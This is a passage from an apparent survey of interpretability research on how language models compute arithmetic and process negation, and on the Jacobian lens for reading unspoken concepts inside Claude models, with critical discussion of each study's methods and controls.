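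In longer expressions, a model can compute an intermediate result at the last token without writing it out. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied problems such as 3 + (6 − 2) in Qwen2.5-14B. The numbers remained readable at their own positions until about layer 30. Then both the intermediate result, 4, and the final result, 7, began to appear at the last token. For one group of expressions, the intermediate result faded as the final one became stronger, as if later layers were converting one into the other. Other expressions followed different patterns, so the model doesn't always follow the order of steps taught at school.

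All of these answers come from one forward pass, and in Llama each also fits in one token. Models such as Gemma 2 9B write one digit at a time, so they calculate differently. Baeumel and colleagues found that just before the model writes the first digit of a three-digit answer, it has a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens, and none for the units. The model may use the tens only to check whether they carry into the hundreds.

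### Rival accounts or different levels

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers describe different parts of the same process. Circles and helices describe how a model stores numbers, while heuristics describe when individual neurons are active. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 can be described as a heuristic or as part of the period-5 circle. Baeumel and colleagues found similar overlaps between heuristics and the digit groups. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group.

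Representing numbers by their digits is also similar to representing them on circles. The units digit is the number's position on the period-10 circle. A circle for the tens digit is a stepped version of the period-100 circle, since it puts every number from 30 to 39 at 108°, while the period-100 circle spreads them from 108° to 140.4°. A probe for one will therefore partly detect the other. Comparing 39 and 40 could distinguish them, because these numbers are 36° apart on the tens-digit circle but only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle.

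The two paths in Haiku also fit this picture. Short periods supply the last digit, and long periods or the straight line supply an estimate of size. This connection is an analogy, because nobody outside Anthropic can check for circles in Haiku. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama fit too. Some respond to the last digit of a sum, which matches a period of 10, and others to whether the sum is odd or even, which matches a period of 2.

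The bag of heuristics covers all four operations, while the helix works less well for multiplication and division. For addition, "bag" understates how organised the neurons are, because Goodfire found that neurons with the same period combine to give a position on a circle. The 28 neurons account for most of one MLP's contribution to addition, but Nikankin and colleagues found important neurons across 16 layers, so these 28 are only part of the mechanism.

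It's also unclear how models get the tens digit right when the units carry. In one test, Baeumel and colleagues started with 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 347 + 415 = 762. If the units group also controlled the carry, the answer should become 582. Over 200 such problems, the model favoured answers like 572, in which only the last digit changes. In this example, choosing the number ending in 2 that is closest to an estimate of 578 would also give 582. The result therefore fits processing each digit separately better than simply combining the last digit with an estimate of the answer's size. The evidence is weak because the average includes many problems where both methods predict the same answer, and because the large groups of neurons may affect more than one digit.

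### What each account predicts about errors

Mistakes can help to distinguish these accounts, because each suggests a different way for addition to fail.

| Account | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Whichever wrong number gets the most combined support |
| Circles or helix | Multiples of 10 if a long period is imprecise, or a neighbouring number if the short periods are |
| Separate digits | One wrong digit, in any position |
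| Last digit plus size estimate | Multiples of 10 if the estimate is too far off, or a nearby number if the last digit is wrong |

The heuristics account makes the least specific prediction. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems Llama got wrong had, on average, more matching heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This finding fits their account, but the account doesn't predict which wrong number the model will output.

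When GPT-J answers a two-digit sum with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the sum involved a carry, as they would be if the model were forgetting to carry the 1. They think the model goes wrong when it converts the helix to an answer, because its logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and so also favour numbers 10 away from the correct one. Circles, separate digits and a faulty size estimate would all produce such errors, so the pattern is mainly evidence against the school method.

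Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in just one digit. Llama was right 92% of the time when the hundreds differed, 97% for tens and 94% for units, whereas a model that compared overall size should do best on hundreds. A slightly wrong size estimate also wouldn't explain errors of exactly 100, so for larger numbers Llama probably relies on something closer to separate digits. Haiku made no mistakes on two-digit sums, so comparing its errors with Llama's would require harder problems than the ones Anthropic traced.

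## How open models process the word "not"

To complete the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a language model has to combine "not" with "amphibian", much as it has to bring two numbers together at one position to add them. Zhou and colleagues, in a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, call the two possible mechanisms suppression and construction. In suppression, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In construction, it represents "not an amphibian" as a concept that directly promotes answers such as "dog". Only construction requires a new concept, which would be a silent intermediate step like "Texas" in the question about Dallas.

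### Registering "not" and still answering "frog"

Zhou and colleagues wrote half of their 162 questions by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4, on subjects such as animals, countries, materials and operating systems. The four templates include plain statements like the one above and openings of lists ("Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:"). Each negated prompt has an affirmative partner with "indeed" in place of "not", and each pair has two candidate answers, such as "frog", which is correct for the affirmative prompt, and "dog", which is correct for the negated one.

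The researchers tested six open base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. Base models have been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions.

Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the affirmative and negated prompts, $y_+$ and $y_-$ their right answers, and $\Delta(P; a, b)$ the logit difference between $a$ and $b$ after prompt $P$. The two accuracies are the shares of pairs for which the right answer has the higher logit:

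$$\text{Acc}_+ = \Pr\big[\Delta(P_+; y_+, y_-) > 0\big], \qquad \text{Acc}_- = \Pr\big[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0\big]$$

Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which "not" moves the model's preference in the right direction, by any amount:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \Pr\big[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)\big]$$

With these invented logits, a model is sensitive to "not" but still gives the wrong answer:

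| Prompt | Logit of "frog" | Logit of "dog" | "Dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 9.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

After "indeed", the model assigns "frog" about 150 times the probability of "dog". After "not", the ratio falls to about 1.6. The difference in the last column rises by 4.5, so the pair counts towards sensitivity, but "frog" is still more likely than "dog", which is wrong for the negated prompt.

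The six models behave much like this. They get 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts right but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing between the two candidates would give 50%. Their sensitivity is between 95% and 98%.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. To check that the shifts weren't noise, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with randomly chosen tokens 500 times per model. The average shift for random tokens was essentially never as large as the shift for the real answers. They also averaged the logits over several right and several wrong answers per prompt, in case a single word such as "dog" was unrepresentative. With this averaging, accuracy on negated prompts rose only to between 53% and 64%.

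### Late attention that works against "not"

An attention head with nothing useful to copy tends to attend to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Zhou and colleagues use this tendency to disable heads. In their Attention Sink ablation, a head can read only from the first token, which holds no information about the question, and from the current position. The head can no longer bring in information from other words, but the MLPs still process whatever is already there. In the six models, the last token already gives 64% to 80% of its attention to these two positions, so the restriction probably disrupts a model less than setting the head's output to zero.

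They applied this to every layer from a starting layer to the last, tried different starting layers, and recorded the best result.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Negated accuracy (%) | Negated accuracy without late attention (%) | Best starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
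| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

All six models answer more negated prompts correctly when researchers reduce attention in the later layers, so something in those layers must be promoting the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "shortcut attention heads", which respond to "amphibian" by promoting associated words such as "frog", whether or not "not" comes before it. The gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best starting layer using the same prompts they used to measure the gains. About a third of the answers are still wrong, so the shortcut can't fully explain the errors.

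The experiment also doesn't identify particular heads, because it switches off all the heads in a layer together, and some of them may be doing ordinary factual recall. When the researchers varied the starting layer, they found that attention after the best one helped only with affirmative prompts, for which "frog" is the right answer.

Reading the answer from an intermediate layer with the logit lens also improved accuracy on negated prompts, but by less, and Llama reached only 53.6%. The logit lens discards the later MLPs along with the later attention, so we would expect smaller gains if those MLPs help produce the right answer.

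Accuracy near 50% could mean that a model is guessing, or that it favours the affirmative answer but sometimes overcomes this bias. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the fall is good evidence of a bias. The researchers suggest that the shortcut heads form during this early period, but they measured the model's answers at each stage, not the heads.

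### From "not gas" to "metal"

The researchers then looked for the components that process "not" correctly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They first took the residual stream at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian", reduced it to two dimensions, and trained a linear classifier to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on prompts it hadn't seen. Early attention must therefore copy some information about "not" onto the negated phrase. But the classifier only has to distinguish a trace of "not" from a trace of "indeed", so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has combined "not" with "amphibian", or that the model uses the information at all.

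Next, they looked for the layers that bring this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. They switched off attention at that token in a small window of layers and moved the window through the model. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the window was centred around layer 14, rose when it was centred around layer 17, and changed little when it was in much later layers. Patching in attention outputs from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers, and Mistral gave similar results. The study's best evidence for two competing mechanisms is that the same intervention has opposite effects only three layers apart.

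The researchers applied the logit lens to the outputs of the attention layers around layer 14 to see what those layers contribute. The highest-scoring tokens included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". These words don't come from the prompt, so they look like the constructed meanings the researchers were searching for.

However, the evidence that the model uses these meanings is indirect, because switching off attention removes everything it delivers in those layers, not just "solid". Zhou and colleagues didn't run the more specific test of replacing "solid" with "liquid" and checking whether the answer changes from a metal to something like water. Researchers ran a similar test when they replaced Texas with California.

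Finally, they searched for the components that turn the constructed meaning into an answer. They measured how much each component $x$ contributes to the logit difference between the two answers, and how much this contribution changes with "not". Leaving out the normalisation step, the score is

$$\mathcal{C}(x, P_-) - \mathcal{C}(x, P_+), \qquad \mathcal{C}(x, P) = \big\langle x_P,\; W_U(y_-) - W_U(y_+) \big\rangle$$

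where $x_P$ is the component's output on prompt $P$ and $W_U(y)$ is the direction that raises the logit of token $y$. The highest scores mostly belonged to MLPs, roughly in layers 17 to 25 of Llama. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to divide the outputs of these MLPs into features. On the prompt about things that aren't gases at room temperature, one feature promoted "metal", "silver" and "metallic". On a prompt about operating systems that aren't open source, another promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

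These are selected examples. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts, with around 50 features each, and found only 13 interpretable features that promote suitable words, across 8 of the prompts. On the other prompts, either the features made no clear sense or the whole effect came from the part of the MLP's output that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The score also selects features that favour the right answer over the wrong one, so we would expect some of them to promote words like the right answer. The researchers didn't switch these features off to see whether the answer changed, so the last step of the mechanism is the least certain.

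### Does construction outweigh suppression?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but that construction is more important. They base this largely on how many prompts showed signs of each. For each negated prompt, they took the ten tokens that attention promoted most in each layer from 10 to 18 and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to find any related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. It found at least one for more than 80% of the prompts. When they gave it the ten lowest-scoring tokens from each layer and asked for words related to Y itself, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe", it found some for just over 30%.

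A word can count as evidence for "not Y" much more easily than for Y. Few words are closely related to Asia, but the name of any place outside Asia is related to "not in Asia". Under the annotator's instructions, weak or speculative connections don't count, but anything logically incompatible with Y counts as evidence for "not Y". In one of the instructions' worked examples, "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable" because something that doesn't decompose remains.

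The annotator also had many chances to find a match, since nine layers with ten tokens each make 90 tokens per prompt. Suppose that an irrelevant token has a 2% chance of passing as "not Y" and a 0.4% chance of passing as Y. These rates are invented, and treating the tokens as independent is a simplification, but the expected shares of prompts with at least one match would be

$$1 - 0.98^{90} \approx 84\%, \qquad 1 - 0.996^{90} \approx 30\%$$

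Chance alone could therefore produce figures like the researchers'. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because both counts peak at layer 14, where switching off attention did the most damage, and there is no obvious reason for accidental matches to be most common there. So there is probably real evidence of both mechanisms, but we can't tell from the gap between 80% and 30% which is more important. The researchers could have estimated the rate of accidental matches by giving the annotator tokens from one prompt and the negated phrase from another, or tokens from the affirmative prompts. They report neither control.

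The count can also miss suppression. Suppose attention adds 3 to the logit of "frog" on the affirmative prompt and only 0.5 on the negated one. "Not" has reduced attention's contribution to "frog" by 2.5, but "frog" won't be among the ten lowest-scoring tokens because attention still promotes it slightly. We can detect this kind of suppression only by comparing the two prompts.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They identified the attention heads whose attention changed most when "not" was added, and the MLP neurons whose changes most favoured the new answer. They then ran the negated question with these components reset to their values from the question without "not", which undoes part of the word's effect. For Gemma 3 12B, they measured how this changed the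 log-probabilities of the original answer ("Madrid") and the new answer (such as "Paris").

| Intervention | Original answer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reset 5 attention heads | +3.44 | −2.34 |
| Reset 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 |
| Reset both | +4.94 | −4.55 |
| Double the neurons' response to "not" | −8.26 | −1.06 |

In the first three rows, the original answer gains more than the alternative loses, so these components seem to suppress "Madrid" at least as much as they promote "Paris". When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to "not", both answers became less likely, but "Madrid" fell much further. Suppression and promotion can't be separated exactly, because probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one answer's probability raises others. Doubling may also push the model outside its normal range. Even so, these measurements don't support the idea that construction dominates.

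Much of the suppression comes from heads that stop retrieving the original answer. In questions where Gemma successfully changed its answer, one head gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the ordinary version and 9% in the negated one. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, which studies factual statements in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, also finds that later layers attend less to the subject when the statement contains "not".

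When the model replaces "Madrid", some heads promote the general category, such as cities, and certain neurons then promote particular members of it. Yoon and colleagues found that these neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was. If "Paris" is the usual alternative for capitals, the neurons promote it for Spain and also for France, where it is wrong. A representation of "not the capital of France" should make "Paris" less likely, so the replacement isn't quite a constructed meaning either.

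The two studies may disagree partly because they use different kinds of questions. "Not gas" rules out a whole class and leaves others with familiar names, such as solids, while "not the capital of Spain" rules out one city and leaves a group that English has no word for. Construction may therefore be more common when there is already a word for the opposite, which would make it similar to the antonym circuit in Haiku. No study appears to have tested both kinds of question in the same model with the same measurements.

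The findings are more consistent about how "not" affects the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" has almost no direct influence on the last token. Attention in the early layers copies information about it onto the words that specify what kind of answer is needed, such as "the capital of", and this information reaches the last token in the middle layers. *How Language Models Compute Negation* similarly reports that models first combine "not" with the relation, instead of reversing a finished answer at the end.

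Yoon and colleagues also calculated the average difference that "not" makes to the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted it from negated prompts. In Llama 3.1, this had the largest effect at layer 13, next to the layer that Zhou and colleagues found with different prompts and a different method. The same subtraction at layer 24 restored the original answer in 42% of cases in Gemma 3 12B (compared with 5% without it) but had almost no effect in Llama, so the location of the effect varies between models.

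### Heads that suppress what they attend to

Earlier research on GPT-2 Small gave reasons to expect suppression. The study of sentences about Mary and John found "negative" heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. These heads seemed odd because they made the model worse at the task.

Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, found a task where such heads are useful. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is". The right answer is "false", which doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. Over 500 prompts, the right answer's logit was on average 1.21 higher than the wrong answer's, which makes the right answer about 3.4 times as likely.

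Several heads in the circuit attend to "true" and lower its logit, and then MLPs in the later layers raise the logit of "false". Five heads and four MLPs reproduce about 85% of the full model's preference. One of these heads, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), is among the negative heads from the sentences about Mary and John. Removing it improved performance on prompts where statement B "matches" statement A and hurt performance when the two were opposites, because the head suppresses what it attends to in both cases.

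It is less clear how the MLPs select "false". In the example that Saraipour and Zhang show, the MLP in layer 10 promotes both "true" and "false", ranking "true" higher. It may raise the scores of both words, with the answer then depending on the heads' suppression of "true". The model also often fails to switch to "true" when the prompt contains "false", and repeats "false" instead. Some of its success on prompts that contain "true" could therefore come from a general preference for "false".

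When there are only two possible answers, suppressing one is enough to select the other. This doesn't work for "not an amphibian", because the model must still choose among all other animals after lowering the scores of frogs and newts. The syllogism circuit therefore doesn't rule out a larger role for construction in open-ended questions. It also has no step for the word "not", because the prompts express negation through "opposites".

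Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, did study explicit negation in the same model, and located it in different heads, mainly in layers 4 to 6. They compared the probability of the same next word after sentences such as "can" and "cannot". Their score is

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

for a target word $t$, and they treat a positive value as a failure. But after "The capital of France is not", we would want "Paris" to become less likely, which makes the score positive. It is therefore hard to tell from this score whether a head helps the model understand negation or hinders it.

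The result also didn't carry over well to other text. Switching off the selected heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences but lowered it slightly on an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads interact differently with the two kinds of text. Either way, a head that matters for negation in one set of templates may not matter for negation in general.

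### Why a model that registers "not" still fails

Newer and larger models also make these mistakes. Yoon and colleagues built a benchmark of 105,048 question pairs, in which the second question adds "not" or an equivalent to the first. When models answered the first question correctly, Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer to the second 71% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

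Some of these repetitions may not be failures to process "not". "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a model trained to be helpful might assume the user made a mistake. This explanation applies less well to the base models that Zhou and colleagues tested, which only had to continue a natural sentence such as "An animal that cannot fly is a".

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to late attention that overrides a correct negation mechanism. Yoon and colleagues think the mechanism is often too weak, partly because models repeat an answer more often when they were initially confident in it. In failed cases, the head that usually shifts attention away from words like "Spain" reduced its attention to them only from 38% to 17%. Suppression therefore leaves part of the original concept active, which may also matter when someone tells a model not to think of something.

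To test their explanation, Yoon and colleagues strengthened each model's response to "not" on questions where the model always repeated its answer. Doubling the response of 256 neurons reduced repetition from 100% to 59% in Gemma 3 12B and to 64% in Llama. Removing what five suppressing heads still retrieved from words like "Spain" reduced it only to 95% and 97%, respectively.

This seems to conflict with the finding that switching off late attention reduced Llama's total errors by about a third. But that ablation removed every head from layer 17 onwards, so the shortcut may be spread over many more than five heads. The studies also used different questions, and Yoon and colleagues used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

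The explanations may be more similar than they look. Attention that retrieves "frog" from "amphibian" helps on an affirmative prompt and hurts on a negated one. We could describe a failure as a shortcut overriding negation, or as negation failing to suppress ordinary recall. If the model fails because it retrieves the original answer unusually strongly, the attention paths from words like "Spain" should support that answer more in failed cases. Yoon and colleagues looked for this difference in four models and did not find it in any of them. So neither study can yet explain why a model fails on one negated question and succeeds on a similar one.

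A training experiment does support the idea that models shift in the right direction but not far enough. Yoon and colleagues exaggerated the model's own response to "not" and trained it to match the result. The target logits are

$$\ell_{\text{target}} = \ell(P_+) + \beta\,\big[\ell(P_-) - \ell(P_+)\big], \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

In the invented example, "not" lowers "frog" from 9.0 to 7.0 and raises "dog" from 4.0 to 6.5. Doubling these changes ($\beta = 2$) gives 5.0 for "frog" and 9.0 for "dog", so the model's answer changes from "frog" to "dog" without anyone supplying the correct answer. The actual method chooses $\beta$ separately for each question and requires a larger margin when the model was more confident in its original answer.

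After this training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 97% of negated questions from the benchmark it was trained on, up from 58%. On five other benchmarks, the rate rose from 47% to 85%. Nearly all the new answers were still of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals. The model's existing response to "not" therefore contains most of the information needed to avoid the original answer. But the training changes weights throughout the model, so these results don't show which components had been too weak.

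### One signal for many forms of negation

Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not", "no" and "cannot". They didn't test other words that express negation, such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". Their account is more likely to extend to these words if models represent different forms of negation in the same way.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found a representation of negation shared across languages. They subtracted a model's activity on affirmative sentences from its activity on matching negated ones, and averaged the differences over 150 pairs to get a direction for negation. They then added this direction to the residual stream while the model translated an affirmative sentence, or subtracted it while the model translated a negated one.

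In Gemma 3 4B, adding the direction made 98% of translations from English negative, and subtracting it removed the negation in 88%. Random directions typically had neither effect. The English direction also worked on sentences in Vietnamese, French and Chinese, although these languages mark negation differently. A single sparse autoencoder feature from layer 4, which responds to negation words in all four languages, worked about as well.

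These interventions add evidence for the first step of the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues describe. Their classifier showed only that information about "not" is present early on, and the interventions show that a model uses such information when it translates. But translating "not" doesn't require working out which animals aren't amphibians, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between construction and suppression.

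The direction also affects some negation that is expressed without a separate word such as "not". In 44 cases, the models had used an English word such as "unwilling" to translate a negated Chinese sentence. Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want". The sample is small, and Nguyen and colleagues leave a proper study of prefixes and of verbs such as "fail" to future work.

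*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, describes a small set of features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusion. The test sentences used made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on stored pairs such as "gas" and "solid". Ablating features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40%, so other components must also contribute.

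These features seem to represent negation separately from whatever it applies to, which is consistent with the early "not" signal in the other studies. But a made-up word has no familiar opposite, such as "solid", for the model to construct, so the experiment doesn't show how the model handles phrases that do have one.

Tariq and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small performed close to chance on artificial logic tasks and seemed to rely on which words were present. This is compatible with the syllogism circuit, which only has to suppress one of two truth values and often fails when the value in the prompt is "false". A model could suppress one of two values without a general representation of negation.

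Even explicit negation markers aren't fully interchangeable. Yoon and colleagues used another language model to remove questions whose meaning changed in unintended ways, and most of these contained "never", which adds a reference to time. They also excluded questions where it was unclear what the negation applied to. Al Mofael and colleagues list such ambiguities and double negation as future work. Sentences like "not all amphibians are frogs" would be a harder test, because the model has to determine what "not" applies to before it can suppress or construct anything.

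## Reading unspoken words in a model's activity

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find "solid" inside a model that was processing "not gas". The method works only if an earlier layer represents information the same way the last layer does. That is roughly true near the end of a model, but in earlier layers the logit lens often produces meaningless fragments. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which corrects for the difference between layers. Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for words that Claude models could say but hadn't said, and to test whether the models reason with them.

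### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose we change the residual stream slightly at one layer and one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that token and at later ones. For small changes the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix, the Jacobian, can describe it. The researchers computed this matrix for the tokens of 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long, and took the average:

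$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; s \le u}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial f_u}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and $f_u$ is the final vector at position $u$, which is the same position or a later one. The mean covers all such pairs of positions in every prompt $p$. To read a vector $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual output step:

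$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the fixed matrix that converts a final vector into logits. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers mostly look at the highest-scoring ones. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a pattern's effect depends on the prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening a "spider" pattern mainly makes "8" more likely. In another text, it might promote "web" or "bite". These effects vary between texts, but if the pattern generally makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point, that effect remains in the average. The J-lens therefore labels the pattern "spider" even in a prompt where it mainly promotes "8".

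Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six, narrowly for two-step factual questions and by more for arithmetic and poetry. The tuned lens adds a correction to each layer that is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate concept. For a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", it showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model. The J-lens predicts the next token worse than either alternative, which suits a tool meant to find the steps before that prediction.

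### The J-space and its size

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer, and there are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. With enough of them, one can build any vector at all. The J-space therefore isn't a separate compartment of the model. It is the set of points that a small number of J-lens vectors can produce with positive weights:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

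The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less. For example, with three J-lens vectors in a plane and $k = 1$, the J-space is three rays from the origin. Most points in the plane lie on none of the rays, but each point has a nearest point on one of them, which is its J-space component.

To estimate how much the J-space holds, the researchers reconstructed the residual stream from J-lens vectors, stopping when another vector helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 vectors. These explained at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they only show the next token. The J-space plays its distinctive role between about 38% and 92% of the way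 through the model.

Twenty-five active vectors do not amount to 25 separate thoughts, since several can relate to the same word. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the list consisted of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words already read at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer.

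### Working out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". In the earlier layers with readable content, the top words included "arithmetic" and "math". "Nine" appeared in later layers and "seven" later still, along with "answer" and "equals". In the final layers the readout switched to "edly", which the model had to write next, and none of the calculation appeared in the copied sentence.

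The researchers repeated the test with other expressions in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from smallest to largest. A trial succeeded if the target was the top word at any layer on any copied token. The success rate was close to zero when the prompt didn't mention the task, and tended to rise with model size when it did. A related test counted the answer as present if it was among the top five words. The answer appeared in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only silent task, but in 72% when the model also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruits. The answer and the other concept appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, against 29% expected from separate runs, while two ordinary concepts shared tokens about as often as expected. Calculating therefore seems to crowd out other content, unlike simply holding a concept.

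The logit lens also shows "nine" and then "seven" in the original example, so the result doesn't depend on the new method. The instruction to concentrate may contribute little, because mentioning a target in the prompt was enough to put it in the readout on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. The readout also can't show whether the model used the nine to get the seven.

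### Ignoring a concept and avoiding a word

The same copying task can test whether a model can keep a concept out of its J-space. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant to the task made the concept appear there less often than telling the model to focus on it, but more often than giving no instruction. Anthropic compares this to people thinking about a white bear after being told not to.

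The comparison with prompts that gave no instruction is misleading, though, because they didn't mention the concept at all. A fairer baseline is prompts that mentioned it without any instruction. Calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence well below that baseline in every model, so the models do have some control. But the wording matters a great deal, because "Whatever you do, do not think about X" left the concept's presence roughly at the baseline.

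We might expect this from studies of negation, in which "not" often weakens a concept without removing it. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same components are responsible.

When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, the readout contained "damn" in 82% of trials and a word beginning with "fail" in 93%. These words never appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept, and they were much rarer in the base model, which Anthropic hadn't yet trained to act as an assistant. The words could mean that Claude notices its own lapse, but they could also be a reaction to the prohibition, since the experiment didn't vary whether suppression failed. Gurnee and colleagues consider their interpretation speculative.

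Another experiment is more informative about negation. The model read a sentence that implied a country, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or one the sentence did *not* describe. The researchers ablated the J-lens vector for "France" in the earlier J-space layers. The model could still name France when asked to, but when it was supposed to avoid France, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Ablating the vector for another country had a smaller effect. In the later layers, ablating "France" made the word less likely in both tasks.

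The model, then, seems to need an early representation of France to avoid saying "France". That fits suppression better than construction, since a ready-made concept of "not France" shouldn't depend on the "France" vector. This evidence covers only questions that rule out a single item, like "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which Yoon and colleagues also found strong suppression.

### Swapping what the model reports

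To test whether the contents of the J-space affect what a model says, the researchers swapped concepts. They measure how strongly the residual stream points along the J-lens vectors of two words, exchange the two values and leave everything else alone. If the coordinates are $c_s$ for "soccer" and $c_r$ for "rugby", the new vector is

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_r)(v_r - v_s)$$

For example, if the vector's coordinates are 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", the swap changes them to 1 and 5. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer when picking a sport, the swap made it report rugby.

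This success is unsurprising because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make a model more likely to say a word. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activity for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space component and the remainder, rescaled both to the same size, and repeated the swaps across 14 categories.

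| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Trials in which the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | – | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | about 93% | 0% |

Clamping means holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. Without the clamp, later layers could detect "rugby" in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. Clamping removed the effect, so even in the few cases where the remainder worked, it seems to have acted through the J-space.

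The 59% and 5% figures are good evidence that the small component matters more for reports than the large one. But the split uses directions chosen for their effect on words, which favours the J-space in any test where the model has to produce the concept's name. A fairer test would require the model to produce something other than that name.

### Swapping the steps of an inference

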